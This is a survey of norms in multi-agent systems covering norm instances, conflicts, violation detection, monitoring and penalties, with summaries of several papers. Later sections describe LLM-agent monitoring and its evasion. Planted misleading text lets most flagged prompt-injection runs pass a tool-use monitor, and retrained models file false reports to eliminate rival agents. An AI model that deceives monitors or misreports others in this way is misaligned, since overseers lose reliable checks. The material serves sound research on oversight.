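A norm such as "return a borrowed battery within ten minutes" is a template. It binds nobody until some robot borrows a battery, and it then binds that robot, for that battery, until a particular time. Researchers call the filled-in version an instance. Its life has four steps:

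1. Something triggers the norm. Here, a robot borrows a battery.
2. The institution creates an instance by filling in the robot, the battery and the deadline.
3. The instance is in force, and the robot has to return the battery.
4. The instance ends. The robot discharges it by returning the battery in time, or violates it by missing the deadline. An instance can also expire without either happening, for example if the operator scraps the battery.

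A prohibition, such as the corridor norm, ends differently from an obligation. If a robot drives against the arrows, it violates its instance of the norm. Otherwise, the instance expires when the robot leaves the corridor.

Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, uses separate conditions to start and end a norm, as Dell'Anna and colleagues do, so an instance of a norm can outlast the condition that triggered it. For example, a smoke alarm might trigger a ban on entering the corridor that lasts until the operator gives the all-clear. If the alarm's battery dies, the ban continues. If the norm's context were instead the set of states in which the alarm is sounding, the ban would end when the battery died.

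Several instances of one norm can be in force together. In this timeline, a single robot borrows two batteries:

| Minute | Event | Instance for battery A | Instance for battery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot borrows A | In force until minute 10 | None |
| 6 | The robot borrows B | In force | In force until minute 16 |
| 9 | The robot returns A | Discharged | In force |
| 16 | The robot still has B | Ended | Violated |

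If a robot borrows batteries A and B, each instance of the norm requiring their return must specify the battery as well as the robot. Otherwise, returning A might discharge both obligations. Criado Pacheco therefore requires every variable in a norm to appear in its activating condition. Here, the condition must be "the robot has borrowed battery *b*" rather than "the robot has borrowed a battery".

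A norm may also exist for some time before it can bind anyone. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, record when an authority declared a norm, when it becomes active and when it expires. The declaration date does not affect compliance, but it can help decide which of two conflicting norms should take precedence.

### Counts-as rules

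A camera in the corridor records only positions. To apply the norm, the institution needs a rule that connects positions to the terms of the norm, such as "moving more than half a metre back towards the entrance counts as driving against the arrows". Under this rule, a robot that rolls back ten centimetres to straighten up does not violate the norm. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C".

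In Criado Pacheco's example, exceeding 50 kilometres per hour in a Spanish town counts as a driving offence, so other norms can refer to driving offences without listing them all. Similarly, Felicíssimo and colleagues describe a norm that requires buyers to pay in the currency of the seller's country. US dollars count as valid currency in the United States and yen in Japan, so the same norm works in both countries.

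A counts-as rule does not oblige or prohibit anything, so no agent can violate it, but changing one can change what a norm covers. If the operator reduced the half metre to five centimetres, the robot that straightened up would violate the corridor norm, even though the norm's wording had not changed. Agents therefore need to know the counts-as rules as well as the norms.

### Contexts that are too wide or too narrow

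Suppose one robot in the building serves as an ambulance and carries a defibrillator. If the corridor norm binds every robot, its context is too wide, because the ambulance robot would have to take the detour during an emergency. Exempting that robot at all times makes the context too narrow, because it could then drive the wrong way on its return trip, when nothing is urgent. A better exception combines role and state, exempting the ambulance robot only while it is answering an emergency call.

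The robot's emergency status should come from whoever dispatches it, because a self-interested robot that sets its own status will declare an emergency whenever the detour is inconvenient.

A narrow trigger has a similar weakness. If the norm starts when a robot passes the entrance, a robot can avoid it by coming in through a side door. Defining the context by states closes this gap, because the norm then applies whenever the robot is in the corridor, however it got there. But agents can still avoid a norm by getting into a state where it doesn't apply. Alcaraz describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. Similarly, some people reportedly adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go outside.

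The designer cannot simply ban agents from relying on exceptions. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road did not create the exception, and may have no other way through. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for an exception if it could have chosen an action that made the exception less likely. The tram could have left on time, so it is responsible for being late.

Alcaraz used this test in three methods for training agents, and compared them in six small simulated environments. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of the six. The simplest method first minimises violations, then minimises disobedience under exceptions the agent caused, and only then maximises reward. It was correct in four environments. The second method also favours routes that obey the norm even after an outside event has lifted it, and was correct in five. The third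 was correct in all six, because it also excuses an agent that triggers an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, an agent might share energy with its neighbours and then buy more under an exception for agents that run short.

Alcaraz acknowledges that others may disagree about the energy case, so the third method's advantage depends on a judgement about what counts as correct. The environments were tiny and completely predictable, and Alcaraz built them to represent the cases that the definition distinguishes. None of the methods handles collusion. One robot could knock over the shelf so that another could drive the wrong way, and the robot that benefited would not be responsible for the exception.

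### Norms addressed to a group

The norm "The robots must report a fallen shelf within five minutes" doesn't specify which robot must report it. If every robot must, the operator of ten robots gets ten reports. If one report is enough, each robot may wait for another to send it, and if none does, the operator has to decide which robots to penalise.

*Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) distinguishes the agents that a norm addresses, the agents that have to act, and the agents that answer for a violation. A law that children under 16 must attend school addresses the children, who also have to act, but their parents answer for a violation. When a removal company hires a subcontractor to move a piano, the contract addresses the company, which also answers for a violation, but the subcontractor has to act.

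Both acting and answering can fall to each member separately, to a representative, or to the group as a whole, which gives nine combinations. Four of their examples are:

| Norm | Who acts | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers must return their reviews by the deadline | Each reviewer | Each reviewer |
| Employees must do a task | Each employee | Management |
| A meeting must have public minutes | The secretary | The chair |
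| A class must clean its room together or miss its break | The whole class | The whole class |

Some group norms have no equivalent for a single agent. A shop may prohibit more than three children from entering together but allow each child to enter alone. If the corridor had a similar limit of four robots, five robots would break the norm together, and the operator would have to decide whether to hold all five responsible or only the last to enter.

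Aldewereld and colleagues write group norms with a separate field for each of the three groups, and each recorded violation lists all three. They treat a representative as answerable only if it has power over the actors. An owner could therefore answer for its own robot, which it can reprogram, but not for a competitor's.

The choice also affects incentives. If the ten robots were jointly responsible for wrong-way trips and split the 5-unit fine equally, a violator would pay 0.5 units and still gain 4.

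### When norms conflict

Two norms conflict when their contexts overlap and no available choice satisfies both. To write this with sets, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the contexts, *A*(*s*) the choices available in state *s*, and *C*₁(*s*) and *C*₂(*s*) the choices that comply with each norm. If an agent could satisfy either norm alone, the two conflict in *s* when

*s* ∈ *X*₁ ∩ *X*₂ and *A*(*s*) ∩ *C*₁(*s*) ∩ *C*₂(*s*) = ∅.

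Suppose that the fire officer adds a rule that robots must not stand still in the corridor. A robot there can drive with the arrows, drive against them or wait, so:

- The arrow rule allows {with, wait}.
- The fire rule allows {with, against}.
- Both rules allow {with}.

The contexts are identical, but the two rules don't conflict as long as the robot can drive on. If a shelf blocks the exit, the robot's only choices are {against, wait}. Driving back breaks the arrow rule and waiting breaks the fire rule, so the rules now conflict. Someone who compared only the texts of the rules could easily miss this.

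Vasconcelos and colleagues use a different definition of conflict, which a program can check more easily. In their system, a prohibition conflicts with an obligation or permission if both cover the same action and agent, and their times and ranges of values overlap. This definition misses the corridor conflict, because both rules are prohibitions. It also counts a prohibition and an overlapping permission as a conflict, although an agent can satisfy both by not using the permission.

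Their definition can also find a conflict with an obligation that an agent could avoid. In their main example, an agent must place a sensor at a point (*X*, *Y*) on a map, and a prohibition covers some of the same points:

| Norm | Range of *X* | Range of *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 10 to 50 | 5 to 45 |
| Prohibition | 5 to 60 | 15 to 40 |
| Overlap | 10 to 50 | 15 to 40 |

By their own standard of compliance, an agent fulfils an obligation by taking any one action within its range. The agent could therefore comply with both norms by placing the sensor at (20, 10), which is within the obligation's range but outside the prohibition's. It could not comply with both if the obligation required a *Y* between 20 and 30, because the prohibition would then cover every point that fulfilled the obligation.

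Some conflicts appear only once the agent works out what an action involves. In a rescue scenario by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a commander must evacuate stranded workers, and bad weather has led to a ban on flying helicopters. The two norms are about different actions, but evacuating the workers involves a helicopter flight. The program can find this conflict only if somebody has recorded that the evacuation involves a flight.

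### Ways to resolve a conflict

Lawyers have traditionally given priority to the norm from the higher authority, the later norm or the more specific one. Another remedy is to trim one norm so that the two no longer overlap. Suppose that the fire officer outranks the building's operator and issued the fire rule after the arrow rule. When the shelf falls, the remedies work as follows:

| Remedy | Result | Difficulty |
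|---|---|---|
| Rank the authorities | The robot backs out | Somebody has to rank every pair of authorities |
| Prefer the later norm | The robot backs out | Reissuing the arrow rule would reverse the result |
| Prefer the more specific norm | No answer | Both rules cover the same robots in the same place |
| Trim one norm | The robot backs out if the operator removes blocked exits from the arrow rule | The operator still needs a reason to trim that rule and not the other |

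Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve conflicts by trimming norms, and use ranking to choose which norm to trim. The system's designer can set a policy of trimming the earlier norm or the norm from the weaker authority. If no policy applies, the newly added norm is trimmed. In the sensor example, trimming the prohibition leaves it covering two strips, with *X* from 5 up to 10 and from just above 50 to 60. *Y* stays between 15 and 40 in both. The result is an ordinary set of norms that agents can read in advance, so they do not have to resolve the conflict themselves.

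Trimming a new norm that conflicts with *n* existing norms, each with *c* conditions, can split it into up to *c*ⁿ pieces. Ten existing norms with three conditions each could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces. If the new norm also had three conditions, trimming the ten existing norms instead would produce at most 30. To withdraw a norm later, the program must restore whatever that norm displaced, so it keeps a history, returns to the point before it added the norm, and adds all the later norms again.

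Trimming can also remove protection where it is needed. In the rescue scenario, one solution lifts the flying ban for the commander's flight to the workers, the dangerous flight the ban would have stopped. Another trims a ban on sharing intelligence so that a partner team unaffected by the weather can fly instead. The program presents these options, and the commander chooses between them.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, combine the later and the more specific norm in one procedure. Their agent follows instructions that a person revises over time, and assumes that anything without permission is forbidden. A permission survives a conflicting prohibition only if the prohibition came earlier and covers at least everything that the permission covers. Their examples concern a woman called Karli:

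| Karli's instructions, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | The agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children", then "Do not share my medical records" | The agent may not tell her children |
| "You may share my medical records", and in either order "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | The agent may share the records, but may not tell her husband about her prescriptions |

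Olson and colleagues prove that the procedure never classifies the same behaviour as both permissible and impermissible. But a consistent result may still not be what Karli wants. In the second example, she may have meant the arrangement with her children to stay in place despite the general ban, which is what would happen if the more specific norm took precedence.

The procedure also judges how specific a norm is by the behaviour it covers, not by its context. Suppose the operator bans driving against the arrows and later permits it when a shelf blocks the exit. Repeating the original ban, even as a reminder, would cancel the permission, because the repeated ban is later and covers the same behaviour. The operator would therefore have to restate every exception whenever they repeated the rule.

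For simplicity, Olson and colleagues treat an obligation as a permission, so "You must share" allows the agent to share but does not make it share. This works for a check that runs before each action, but that check cannot detect when an agent fails to do something it must do.

When many norms conflict at once, resolving them pair by pair may not give a good overall result. Joyce (2025), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, aims to keep the most important and relevant norms. One of Joyce's two techniques, graph colouring, labels the points of a network so that linked points get different labels.

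### Permissions that create obligations

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these ideas to agents built on language models. Its program, AgenticRei, uses a policy language based on deontic logic. It checks every tool use and every message to another agent before allowing it, and the language model has no part in the decision.

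The program reduces each request to the actor, the action and its target. It then permits the action, prohibits it, or refuses it because no rule permits it. It also refuses the action if an error or timeout occurs. Blocking actions in this way is called regimentation.

A permission can carry an obligation. Unlike a fallback duty, this obligation arises from an act that the rules allow. In one example, an agent may install software on a managed computer, but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. Granting the permission creates an instance of this obligation. The program records it with a deadline, sends it to the agent with the result of the installation, and alerts somebody if the deadline passes. In the corridor, a similar policy could let a robot back out when a shelf blocks the exit, and require it to report the shelf within a minute.

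Context consists of constraints on the agent, the action or the resource, such as "this is a managed computer". The program also uses categories to apply norms, much like a counts-as rule. If the domain description classifies genetic test results as protected health information, a ban on reading protected health information covers them without naming them. A dispensation is an exception to an obligation. For example, a payments agent must file a report on certain transactions within 15 days unless the other party is legally exempt.

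When two rules conflict, the policy writer states which has priority. For example, one rule prohibits exporting regulated data, and another permits it for agents with a credential from a named compliance authority. The writer gives the permission priority, so an agent with a credential from anyone else still cannot export the data. An auditor can see this choice, but the writer has to anticipate the conflict. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their language has no way to check a policy for conflicts before use.

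Joshi and colleagues tested the system with a prototype and worked examples. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check actions as they happen. The prototype simulated credential verification by matching the issuer's name, without checking cryptographic signatures. They did not measure whether agents fulfilled their obligations or whether people could write correct policies in the language. They argue that common policy languages cannot express these requirements, but they also describe how a policy author could add an obligation to one of those languages by writing a separate rule and linking it by hand, so the difference is partly one of convenience.

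Their payments example shows how easy it is to specify a context wrongly. The policy is meant to stop an agent from making high-value payments without treasury approval. But it refuses anything it doesn't explicitly permit, and the only payments it permits are those with treasury approval. Taken alone, it would therefore block every unapproved payment, however small. The reporting duty is attached to the same permission, so an approved small payment would also trigger a report. Both problems come from a missing condition on payment size, which a test with one small payment would have revealed.

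## Violation: what counts as one and what can be detected

A violation is behaviour that breaks a norm in force, whether or not anyone notices. The state-based definition given earlier, which Fagundes and colleagues use, applies to one state at a time. Within the norm's context, an agent violates a prohibition by being in a target state and an obligation by being in any other state. In the corridor, a robot violates the norm only by moving against the arrows, so a single reading of its position and direction is enough to detect a violation. Checking a rule with a deadline takes more than a single reading, unless the state also includes a clock.

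### Runs that end in the same state

Suppose a robot borrows a battery at minute 0 and has to return it within ten minutes. In one run it returns the battery at minute 8, and in another at minute 12. At minute 20, both runs are in the same state, with the battery in the rack, but only the second run included a violation.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, therefore define violation on runs. Their norms have a condition, a target and a deadline, as in the notation of Dell'Anna and colleagues. A program goes through the run state by state and only has to remember whether the norm is in force:

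1. If the condition is true, the norm comes into force.
2. An obligation in force ends when its target becomes true. If the program reaches a state where the deadline is true and the target is false, it reports a violation.
3. A prohibition in force ends when its deadline becomes true. If the program reaches a state where the target is true and the deadline is false, it reports a violation.

In the later run, the program reaches minute 10 with the battery still missing and reports a violation. A battery that comes back exactly at minute 10 is on time by this definition but late by the temporal-logic formula of Neufeld and colleagues, so an institution has to tell agents which definition it uses.

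A monitor can detect a broken prohibition as soon as the prohibited thing happens, but it can detect a broken obligation only at the deadline, or at the end of the run if there is no deadline. For example, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a temporal-logic language for checking how language-model agents use tools. Its program can block a call that would break a rule about order, but it can check rules such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" only afterwards.

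Judging an agent only by its final result misses violations along the way. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs in which an agent answers the same question about some code. In one, the agent searches the files, reads the relevant one and answers from it. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without using tools. The rules require the agent to search before answering, to call the file reader, and to have a source in the tools' output for everything its answer mentions. The second run breaks all three rules, although its answer is just as correct.

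*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. A customer with seven reservations asked an agent to find and cancel the ones booked by mistake. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them, scored the same run 85 out of 100. Four times, the agent had written to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited.

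AgentPex also marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. This step came from a plan AgentPex had generated for the customer's request, not from the rules it had extracted from the instructions. Skipping the step may have been careless, but it wasn't a violation if no rule given to the agent required it.

### One breach or several

A robot that drives the wrong way for three steps passes through three violating states, but whether it has committed one violation or three depends on how the norm is written. Under the definition by Alechina and colleagues, a norm lapses right after a violation unless its condition is true again. If the condition is "the robot is in the corridor", the norm comes back into force at every step, and the robot commits three violations. If the condition is "the robot has just entered the corridor", the robot commits one violation,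 and the norm stops binding it for the rest of the trip. The robot then has no further reason to turn round, although one violation may seem the fairer count.

Many older logics could not count repeated violations. Anderson's V records only that a violation has occurred, and later versions that labelled V with the norm could not distinguish a second breach of that norm from the first. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum replace V with a violation modality, a logical operator that records the norm, the agent, the time from which the norm applied and the time of the violation. Two breaches of the same norm can be told apart because their times differ. A violation stays on record permanently, and a program identifies a new one by comparing its time with the current time.

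Acts and omissions need different operators, because an omission has no moment at which the agent does something wrong. For a repeated duty such as paying rent, Mellema and Dignum compare the number of deadlines that have passed with the number of payments and earlier violations combined. If the deadlines outnumber them, there is a new violation. Suppose that a tenant pays in January, misses February and pays again in March:

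| Deadline | Deadlines so far | Payments so far | Earlier violations | New violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| February | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| March | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |

Counting earlier violations keeps a missed February payment from producing another violation in March. A tenant who pays twice in January has also covered February.

The logic counts repairs and punishments separately. If someone throws three cans on the ground in a plaza and then picks one up, two violations remain unrepaired, and a second norm can impose a fine for those. However, the logic can also count one act twice. Throwing a can implies littering, so Mellema and Dignum's litterer commits one violation by throwing the can and another by littering. The three steps in the corridor would likewise produce three violations, each at a different time. To get one violation per trip, the norm's author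 would have to choose a different target, such as completing a trip against the arrows.

### Breaking a norm and meaning to

None of these definitions includes intention. A robot that ignores the arrows to save 4 units violates the corridor norm, and so does one whose map shows them pointing the wrong way, though an institution may want to treat the two differently.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call an intentional violation disobedience and divide it into four types:

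| Type | Example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Penalise it, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the violation, but waive or reduce the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post health images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Penalise them, and record the protest for whoever reviews the norms |
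| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to afford the fines | Penalise it, exclude it from the reform process, and review the penalties |

Unintentional violations get a milder response, and prompt the institution to explain its norms better.

A justified exception in the scheme by Slavkovik and colleagues differs from an exception in the norm's context. If the context of the corridor norm excludes blocked exits, a robot that backs out has not violated anything. Under the scheme, the robot has committed a violation, but the operator waives the penalty. This lets the operator see how often robots need the exception.

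The institution sorts violations partly by the reasons agents give. To keep agents from inventing emergencies, it accepts only justifications that are relevant, fit the recorded account and do not conflict with reliable evidence. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a protest against the norm and a willingness to accept the penalty. Trolling requires evidence such as boasting, and a lack of reasons is not enough. A violation that meets none of these tests and has no valid excuse counts as a direct violation.

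A picture of the exit would show whether a shelf had fallen, but many justifications leave no such evidence, and a language model can easily produce plausible ones. Nobody has tested the scheme empirically. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that they would have learned no more from a toy system than they did from conceptual analysis. They also assume that the institution never makes mistakes, so how often it would misclassify real violations is unknown.

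### Missed violations and false accusations

An institution can respond only to the violations it detects. Fagundes and colleagues describe detection with a function D(norm, state), which gives the probability that the institution detects a violation of that norm in that state. In the corridor, D might be 0.9 near the cameras and 0.1 halfway between them.

Their simulation uses a single detection probability for all norms and states, between 0.01 and 0.13. Longer breaches are easier to detect. If each step has an independent 0.13 chance of detection, the chance of detecting a three-step breach at least once is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%. At 0.01 per step, it is about 3%.

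The function gives a probability of detection only where there is a violation, so it accounts for missed violations but not for false accusations. When most agents obey, even a low rate of false accusations can make a monitor's reports unreliable. Suppose that robots make 1,000 trips, 20 of them the wrong way, and that cameras detect 90% of the wrong-way trips and mistakenly flag 2% of the others. The operator then receives 18 correct accusations and about 20 false ones, so more than half are false.

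Some norms cannot be checked by any available monitor. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, give two reasons: the norm may depend on something the monitor cannot observe, or checking it may take too much computation even when all the information is there. They call a monitor partial if it cannot tell certain runs apart. The designer can then switch to a monitor that observes more, if one exists, or weaken the norm until the current monitor can check it.

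### Replacing a norm with one that a monitor can check

Alechina and colleagues worked out how to weaken a norm as little as possible. Suppose a road has a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera detects whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can detect a violation at 80 but cannot distinguish a legal 60 from an illegal 70. For those two speeds, the monitor returns "undefined" instead of "violated" or "not violated".

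The solution is to enforce a ban on driving faster than 70. This misses the cars at 70, but it never penalises a car at 60. In general, Alechina and colleagues change each part of a norm in the agent's favour:

| Part | In a prohibition | In an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Only cases where it is certainly true | Only cases where it is certainly true |
| Target | Only what certainly counts as the forbidden thing | Anything that might count as the required thing |
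| Deadline | Any sign that it may have passed, so the ban ends early | Only when it has certainly passed |

They prove that the new norm never produces a false accusation, and that any other checkable norm with this property misses at least as many violations. This assumes that the monitor's observations are correct, though they may be incomplete. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the norms, and they show that no method is likely to avoid this.

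If the corridor has cameras only at its two ends, the operator can see where each robot enters and leaves, and so can check the norm "do not enter by the exit or leave by the entrance". A robot that drives in correctly, reverses for a few metres in the middle and then drives on breaks the original norm but not this one.

Violations are harder to detect when a norm concerns quality. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a university rule that lecturers must return feedback to students by a deadline. A program can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but it cannot easily judge whether the feedback is any good, so a lecturer could pass the check with filler.

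Alechina and colleagues suggest that agents should know which norms are really in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But a self-interested driver who learns the camera's limits will drive at 70. The approximation is a good way to decide whom to penalise, but announcing it in place of the original norm loses whatever compliance the original would have produced by itself.

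### Checking recorded tool use

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which give a monitor a convenient record to check. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked such records against five obligations written in temporal logic. Each required approval before one risky type of action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out or operating devices. The records came from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of runs in which attackers try to get an agent to do something harmful.

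| Runs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o with no attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn. The obligations therefore performed no better than a list of risky actions would have. The 29.3% are false positives if the original request to pay a bill counts as an approval. If only a confirmation of the specific payment counts, they are violations, even though nobody attacked the agent.

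This problem seems fixable. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service runs, 52.5% of 1,980 records contained explicit permission from the user before the agent changed anything.

More specific rules also helped. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about moving money with one that flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared earlier in the account's data. The share of ordinary runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

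However, a monitor that relies on the record can fail if the record is misleading. When Kekatos and colleagues planted misleading text in the material that the agent read, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. Changing the rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent had made itself stopped the evasion completely, without affecting detection or the share of ordinary runs flagged.

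Timing can also decide whether an act is a violation. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, exporting data 12 hours after consent is allowed, but the same export after 48 hours is a violation. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own records to demonstrate this, because AgentDojo and STAC don't include times.

Omissions are harder to find in a record of actions, because nothing marks the place where an action is missing. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a program for in-car assistants that works out which actions an agent still owes. Suppose that a policy requires all windows to be shut when the air conditioning is on. When the agent proposes to switch it on, the program does the following:

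1. It takes the latest readings from the windows and adds the effects of everything the agent has done since or now proposes. If an action failed, it marks the result as unknown.
2. It lists the action needed for each window that would still be open.
3. It removes the actions that the agent has already taken or included in its proposal.

Any remaining actions are still owed, and the program returns them to the agent as a list ready to carry out. The agent can therefore correct an omission before it becomes a violation.

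Elkoussy and Perez tested what happens when a monitor intervenes during a run. In one version, the monitor blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of seven models, and the agents rarely repeated the call. A stricter version ended the run after an agent had broken the same rule three times. For four of the seven models, this led to worse compliance than either the warnings or no intervention, because an agent cannot recover once the run has ended.

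### Language models as judges

A monitor can use temporal logic to check whether an approval came before a payment, but not whether an advertisement is deceptive. To detect violations of norms like a ban on deceptive advertising, the monitor has to interpret what happened, and researchers increasingly use language models for this.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. The models answered eight questions about each, including what the norm was, whether someone had violated it, and whether anyone had scolded the violator. Average accuracy was 95.33% for the stories and 83.58% for the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on the stories and 92.5% on the comic strips.

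The models' median accuracy was 95.8% on cases with a violation and 90.6% on cases where everyone complied. They did worst, at 75%, on cases where somebody punished bystanders for failing to punish a violator. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The norms were also familiar and would have appeared many times in the training data. A judge in a working system may have to apply unfamiliar rules to agents with an interest in misleading it.

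### When agents report each other

An institution that cannot watch everyone can ask agents to report each other. Ye and Steinhardt tested how well this works when some of the agents misuse the reports. They simulated three competitive environments:

- In the social media marketing described earlier, the norms followed Meta's advertising policies.
- In the chatbot competition, two agents answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's policies and prohibited harmful content and breaches of privacy, among other things.
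- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish at the start. The norms required sustainable fishing and honest reporting, following a United Nations code of conduct.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and half of the agents were bad actors. Of the four kinds of bad actor, one was the models mentioned earlier, retrained on bad advice and insecure code. The other three were ordinary models with adversarial instructions, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system. Ye and Steinhardt tested each kind in all three environments and ran each of the 12 combinations eight times.

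GPT-5 mini reviewed each agent's last three rounds to judge whether the agent had actually violated a norm. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and most of its errors were missed violations.

The retrained models misused reports without being told to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. Only the retrained bad actors reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that removing any rival helps an agent that competes for votes, whereas in a fishery it helps most to remove the agents that overfish. The abuse increased with more training on the bad data, but not noticeably with more intense competition.

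They compared five ways of handling reports. In all of them, the penalty was removal from the competition.

- **Naive:** any report removes the accused agent.
- **Checked:** a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire:** works like Checked, but also removes the reporter if the report turns out to be false.
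- **RepVote:** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and checks an accused agent only once the combined reputation of its accusers is high enough.
- **EscRepVote:** works like RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

Checked leaves false reporters free to try again in the next round. Backfire stops them, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse. The two reputation rules try to separate them by looking at an agent's whole record. In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has the reputation

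(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. After one false report, its reputation falls to 1/2, and a single report from it no longer does. The weakness of RepVote is that an agent can mix true and false reports and keep a fair reputation indefinitely. EscRepVote prevents this by replacing *f* with

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*),

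where *k* sets how heavily false reports count. With *k* = 3, the reputations of agents that file equal numbers of valid and false reports would be as follows. The middle column shows a rule that counts each false report three times but does not escalate.

| Valid and false reports | RepVote | False reports count three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
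| 4 of each | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 of each | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Marketing, retrained bad actors | Chatbots, retrained bad actors | Fishery, retrained bad actors | Lowest score in the 12 settings | Settings in first place | Settings in first or second place |
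|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 | 3 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 | 11 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable rule, although Backfire came first more often. Backfire did best when bad actors were instructed to abuse the reports, because they filed so many false ones that Backfire quickly removed them. But with retrained bad actors in the chatbot competition, it did worse than random removal. In the marketing environment with bad actors told only to win, Backfire had removed about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end, but it had also removed about twice the share of compliant agents. An institution that doesn't know what kind of bad actors it will face should therefore prefer EscRepVote.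 EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

EscRepVote responds to a false report by giving that agent's future reports less weight, never by removing the agent. It relies on other agents to report that agent's violations. This protects honest agents that make mistakes, but it can take longer to remove violators.

An agent counts as a violator in the scores if it committed even one violation during the run, so the scores don't show whether a rule distinguishes a single lapse from persistent misconduct. There were only two types of agent, good and bad, and the only penalty was removal. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a sophisticated adversary could try to deceive the language model that checks the reports, which their bad actors were not set up to do. All the rules except Naive depend on that model, and the one they used had only 0.6 billion parameters.

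## Penalties and the agent that weighs them

Catching violators does little unless agents consider the penalty before they act. So far the corridor rule has carried a fine of 5 units, slightly more than the 4 that a wrong-way trip saves. That is enough if the operator catches every offender and the robots know it. Otherwise the fine has to be larger, and in some cases no fine works.

### Forms of penalty

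A penalty can be any consequence that the violator would rather avoid. In a scenario about energy trading, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, have a regulator fine a power company between 1% and 5% of its monthly profit, or bar a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. In an example from Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, a conference blacklists reviewers who miss its deadline. Penalties like these differ in how they reach the agent:

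| Form | Example | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of utility | The operator deducts 5 units | The amount deducted |
| Forced change of state | The operator turns the robot round | The progress it had made |
| Lost standing | A conference blacklists a late reviewer | Whatever others now refuse it |
| Suspension | A broker may not sign contracts for 30 days | The business it would have done |
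| New obligation | A passenger without a ticket has to pay a fine | Nothing, unless it pays or somebody makes it pay |

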